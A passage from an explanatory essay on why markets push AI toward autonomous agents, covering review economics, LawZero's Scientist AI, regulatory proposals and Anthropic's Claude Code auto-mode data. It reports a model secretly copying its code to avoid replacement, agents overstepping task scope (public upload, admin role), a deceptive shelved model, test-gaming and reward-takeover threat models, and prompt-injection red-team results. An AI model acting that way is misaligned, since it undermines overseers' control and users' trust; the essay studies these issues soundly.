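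This calculation leaves out harm to third parties. Suppose a mistake costs the company $1,500 and its customers another $5,000. Review would prevent $6,500 of harm for every $2,000 spent, but the company still saves money by dropping the review.

It also leaves out rare catastrophes. Suppose one task in ten million causes $1 billion of damage, and review would prevent half of these cases. Preventing them alone makes review worth $50 a task. But a company with $50 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so this protection is worth at most $2.50 a task to its owners. If the company runs 100,000 tasks a year, the first such case will take a century to occur, on average.

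### Scientist AI

Bengio accepts that the market is producing agents but wants to build an alternative. In 2025 he proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it, and founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it. In *Introducing LawZero*, he cites an experiment in which a model learned that it was about to be replaced and secretly copied its code into the system where the new version would run.

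He blames training. Developers first train models to imitate people, who have drives of their own, and then reward answers that users approve of, which can teach a model to please or manipulate them. The latest design, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out, changes both steps and keeps action separate:

- Data: the system records most text as something that somebody claimed. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that states its product is safe. The statement is evidence that the company said so, and whether the product is safe remains a separate question.
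- Prediction: a model called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true, given all the data. Training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its answers, so it has no reason to shape them for effect.
- Action: separate code, which people can inspect, proposes actions such as installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the odds of harm if the system goes ahead and if it holds back. If going ahead raises the odds by more than a set amount, a guardrail blocks the action.

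Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A serious harm could get past the guardrail only if the Predictor underestimated the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible Predictors are wrong in that way, and nothing in the training favors them. For example, if a harmful plan needed ten false answers and each had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of arising, the chance of all ten would be one in 10²⁰. The chances could not be multiplied like this if the errors had a common cause, so the argument depends heavily on the assumption that coordinated errors are rare.

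The proof covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of larger agents built around it. The paper also states what the data step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

On its own, Scientist AI's Predictor only gives advice, so it faces Gwern's objection that customers want the job done. The extra code lets it act, and because the guardrail is a machine, nobody has to wait for a person to approve each step. That removes much of the economic pressure against safety checks. But the design rules out training that rewards results in the world, which is how developers have made recent agents so capable. It may also be expensive, because the long-term plan, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), is to train the core of the system from scratch.

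LawZero's 2026 result is mathematical and does not establish how well a trained Predictor would perform compared with ordinary models. In July, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero will use to train and evaluate the main components at scale (LawZero, 2026). LawZero's more modest first aim is to build a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. One advantage is that developers could buy it without giving up agents. By Grace's reasoning, though, a good guardrail reduces the harm from side effects, so buyers may respond by using more autonomous agents. LawZero itself is now researching agentic extensions, as it explained in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

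### Proposals to limit agents

Others want to restrict what developers may build. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made the case for tool AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sees the main danger in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He thinks people could get most of the benefits they hope for from systems that lack at least one of the three, such as a program that excels only at predicting protein structures. He wants governments to cap the computing power that developers use for the largest systems, and to impose strict liability on developers whose systems combine all three, so that they pay for harm even if they were careful.

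If the company were liable for the $5,000 its mistakes cost customers, it would bear the full $6,500, and review would again save it money. Liability would do less to prevent the billion-dollar accident, because the company could not pay more than it has. That is a reason to combine liability with compulsory insurance or limits on what companies may build.

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and three co-authors, including Bengio, proposed such a limit in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024). They were concerned about agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods more effectively than people can. Such an agent might get the most reward by taking control of the reward's source and stopping anyone from interfering. Testing may not reveal this, because a capable agent could recognise the test and behave well until it was over, and a test that gave it a real opportunity to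 escape would be dangerous. They therefore argue that governments should bar developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should monitor the resources needed to make them. Companies could still let less capable agents work unsupervised, so the ban targets far-reaching goals more than autonomy.

Alan Chan and colleagues argued in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) that serious harm can begin much earlier. They describe agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic when people specify less about how it should reach a goal, and when it affects the world more directly, pursues goals more consistently and plans further ahead. They expect harms including slow damage to whole societies and a gradual loss of collective control, neither of which would appear as a cost in one buyer's accounts.

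In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, rank systems by how much control the user gives up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code without human constraints. Mitchell and her colleagues argue that the risks to people increase at each level and that developers should stop before the last one. That limit is hard to enforce because coding agents now routinely write and run code, and whether one counts as fully autonomous depends on restrictions that the user can often loosen.

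For any of these limits to work, breaking it has to cost a company more than the company gains. Suppose the company with the $20 reviews runs a million tasks a year and loses $500 on each mistake. Dropping review saves it $20 million and leads to 10,000 more mistakes, which cost it $5 million. It is $15 million a year better off and can undercut competitors that obey the rules. If regulators catch one offender in ten each year, the fine has to exceed $150 million to remove the advantage. Governments have a similar problem, since a ban in one country may move the work to another.

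The advantage of defecting depends on how much more productive unified agents are. Drexler thought that if safety does little to slow development, only bad actors would build unsafe systems, and governments could deal with those developers accordingly. If unified agents are far more productive, as Ngo expected, ordinary companies will also be tempted to defect, and the rules will have to be strong enough to restrain all of them.

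## What developers and buyers have done

### Systems that act

Major AI developers already sell agents and have said they mean to build more capable ones. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) described Anthropic's goal as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", whose members could each work alone on a task for days or weeks. Google introduced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 as a model for "the agentic era". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jensen Huang has called agents a "multi-trillion-dollar opportunity", though his company, Nvidia, sells the chips they run on.

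Researchers at these companies do not always treat more autonomy as better. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks systems by autonomy, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. It notes that a lower level may suit a task even when a model could handle a higher one.

Anthropic applied to list its shares on October 26, 2026. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it had to disclose where its money comes from, which makes the filing better evidence of its incentives than its essays are. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that Anthropic calls its agents "Virtual Collaborators". They include Claude Code, which writes and tests software, and Claude Cowork, which opens files and applications to do office work. In September, Anthropic began merging Cowork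 with its more tool-like chat app into one product, so a user can ask a question and then hand over a long task in the same conversation.

Anthropic's pricing gives it a reason to want customers to delegate work to agents. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from customers who pay by usage, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. An agent that reads files, writes code and runs tests processes far more text than a chatbot answering one question, so it brings in more money. Lower costs per task strengthen this incentive. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, so customers who pay by usage have to run two-thirds more tasks to bring in the same revenue.

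According to the filing, business users on the Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026, while the top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much. As the website Amplifying points out, this compares the heaviest spenders in one group with the average of the other. If the top 5% spent $1,500 a month and all other Claude Code users spent $75, the average Claude Code user would spend about $146, roughly twice as much as the average non-user. The gap shows that some customers will pay a great deal for an agent, but not how much a typical one pays. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, but that figure covers all its products.

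The filing also bears on whether competition forces developers to move fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called for slower development, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in on its own and will do the rest only if the whole industry does. Critch and Christiano expected competition to put companies in this position, although a company that wanted to move fast anyway would also have reason to describe itself this way.

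Agents can also do much more than they could when these plans began. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

### What happens to approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best evidence on whether people stop approving each step an agent takes. The company analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. For Claude Code, it measured how long the agent worked each turn before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median stayed around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over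 45 minutes in early January 2026.

That figure then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks. The earlier rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models cannot fully explain it. Anthropic thinks its models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, intervening when something goes wrong. Some of the difference may also arise because people who distrust the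 agent stop using it early.

Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls on its API, which are single actions such as running a piece of code. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. The estimates are uncertain because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic cannot see everything its customers do, such as any later review of the work.

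In August 2026, Anthropic went further and removed step-by-step approval from Claude Code's default settings on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that under the old default, the agent asked before it changed any file or ran any command, so a user could not start a large task "and walk away". Now a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own environment. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) gives the company's reason, which is also Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law: human review of every command "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

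Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also argues that users' approvals had provided little protection. Users approved 97% of the permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers used the agent on a coding task, and the experimenters replaced one prompt partway through with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

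These numbers greatly lower the value of a human check. The $20 reviewer in the earlier example, who catches half the mistakes, pays off if a mistake costs more than $2,000. A reviewer who catches 13.6% pays off only above about $7,350, and one who catches 5% only above $20,000. A click costs much less than $20, but a buyer still has little reason to keep a person clicking when an automated check catches far more mistakes and costs almost nothing.

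However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers with something to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation of the safety claims. He doubts that any such check could catch an instruction to install an ordinary-looking software package that secretly steals data.

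The new default is an automated guardrail like the one LawZero hopes to sell, but with a different design. Its effect on buyers matches the prediction in Grace's argument. Anthropic says the guardrail makes it more practical to leave an agent working for hours. Business customers who adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The customers who chose to adopt it may already have been the most productive, so the guardrail may not have caused the whole increase.

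### Where people still decide

Claude Code users approved 97% of individual commands but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. People seem to give up approving steps where their review adds little and keep approving those where it adds more, much as Yudkowsky suggested in 2012.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. Across about 400,000 interactive sessions, people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made around 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, ranging from about five for novices in the subject to about 12 for experts. The study excludes sessions that run without a person present, which make up a substantial share of use, so it probably overstates how much people decide.

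How much people delegate also depends on the product they use. In its June 2026 Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic compared sessions that produced blog posts or articles. The requests were similar, but the median conversation in the chat app or Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt. Claude Code sessions were more autonomous even when the same model did the work. This suggests that a company can change how much people delegate by redesigning the software around a model, so incentives can affect autonomy without any change in training.

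People also stayed involved in the more valuable work, which looks more like augmentation than automation. In chat and Cowork conversations, Claude wrote more per turn on tasks from higher-wage occupations than on tasks from lower-wage ones, but users also took about one and a half times as many turns.

The March edition of the index contains weak evidence that businesses were taking work back from AI. Anthropic (2026) reported that automation "decreased sharply" in its API data between November 2025 and February 2026. The main text does not explain the fall, but a change in what the data contained may account for some of it. Claude Code had grown to a large share of API traffic, and it splits a coding job into many small calls, each of which Anthropic labels as a separate task. One of these calls, read alone, may not show that a person handed over the whole job. Over the same three months,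 sales outreach, such as researching customers and drafting emails to them, at least doubled its share of API work, and so did monitoring markets and proposing trades.

### How far businesses have gone

Surveys of businesses cover more than one developer's customers, but they depend on what employees say about their own companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports the annual survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their companies were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the figure stayed at 22%.

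The share of respondents who credited AI with any effect on their company's operating profit was unchanged at 37%, although 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. About 20% said running costs had limited their use of AI. Large companies may be investing in expectation of later returns, or following competitors for fear of being left behind. Either motive would create demand for agents without showing that agents are already better value than tools.

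Companies have also replaced fewer workers than they expected to. About a third of respondents in the 2025 survey predicted that AI would reduce their company's workforce within a year, but only about half that share reported a reduction in 2026. In the latest survey, 39% expect a reduction in the coming year.

Some companies seem to have become more cautious about removing people from important decisions. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat about changes to production systems, the live software that customers and staff depend on. In July, 75% of respondents whose companies used autonomous agents said they already let agents make some of these changes after automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The share who expected to keep human review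 for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

One month is a short time for companies to change their minds so much, and the two surveys had different respondents, all self-selected readers or panel members. The August survey had only 140 respondents. More of them had the final say over buying AI than in July, but the drop was just as clear among those decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%. A plausible reason for caution is that 61% of respondents whose companies test AI before deployment had seen an agent or AI feature pass those tests and then fail with customers in the past year.

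This caution is compatible with Claude Code's new default, because a bad command on a programmer's own machine usually does little harm, whereas a bad change to a live system can stop a company from trading. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems. Some of its customers have moved the human check to the end of the job. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished code in the morning. Because one review covers hours of work, it hardly slows the agent down.

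### Control and far-reaching goals

Buyers who stop approving each step still want an agent to stay within its task. Anthropic describes several cases in which its own agents did not. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site. In another case, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. A classifier stopped both actions.

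An agent that gives up at the first error is not worth much, so buyers have reason to pay for persistence. Finding another method when the first one fails is also part of goal-directedness. In these cases, however, Claude persisted at small tasks that a person had given it, and nothing suggests that it was pursuing any goal beyond them. The incidents are better evidence that incentives favour resourcefulness within a task than that they favour far-reaching goals.

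Developers also compete over how well they control their agents. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to hide malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models running with the new default, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in a comparable mode. OpenAI had released a newer version of that mode by the time Anthropic published the result. A successful attacker could steal the customer's data or money, so customers have good reason to choose the safer product. Many of Anthropic's customers make no multiyear commitment, according to Fried, so they can leave quickly if an agent harms them. Harm to other people gives them much less reason to leave, which is why Grace expected buyers to choose more agency than is best for society.

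Some developers have also held back products or promised limits before customers forced them to. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI was willing to delay sales to avoid releasing a poorly controlled agent, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay was short. It is unclear how much of the decision was due to expected demand and how much to fear of an accident or of regulators.

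The decision is weak evidence of which goals training produces. OpenAI tested how the model behaved in situations it had arranged. A model could pass because it has no harmful goals or, as Cohen and his co-authors warned, because it recognises the test. A developer that withholds failing models changes which ones reach customers, but it may also favour models that hide their faults well.

Microsoft expressed similar preferences in a draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The education technology magazine THE Journal reported that, under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A company would be unlikely to write this if it thought buyers wanted agents that put their goals above everything else. But the draft only describes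 how Microsoft wants its models to behave, and the company had not yet used it in training. Even after it does, training that rewards a model for completing tasks will work against the rule about not working around obstacles.

Driverless taxis show that some of the three claims can be true without the others. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a safe tool, leaves the driving to a person. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now sells rides in driverless cars, which make more than half a million trips a week. The cars act without anyone approving each turn, but they have no aims beyond the trip. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers.

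Even so, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways that month, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country, though the cars continued to drive in cities. Passengers had kept buying rides, but a regulator intervened on behalf of everyone else on the road.
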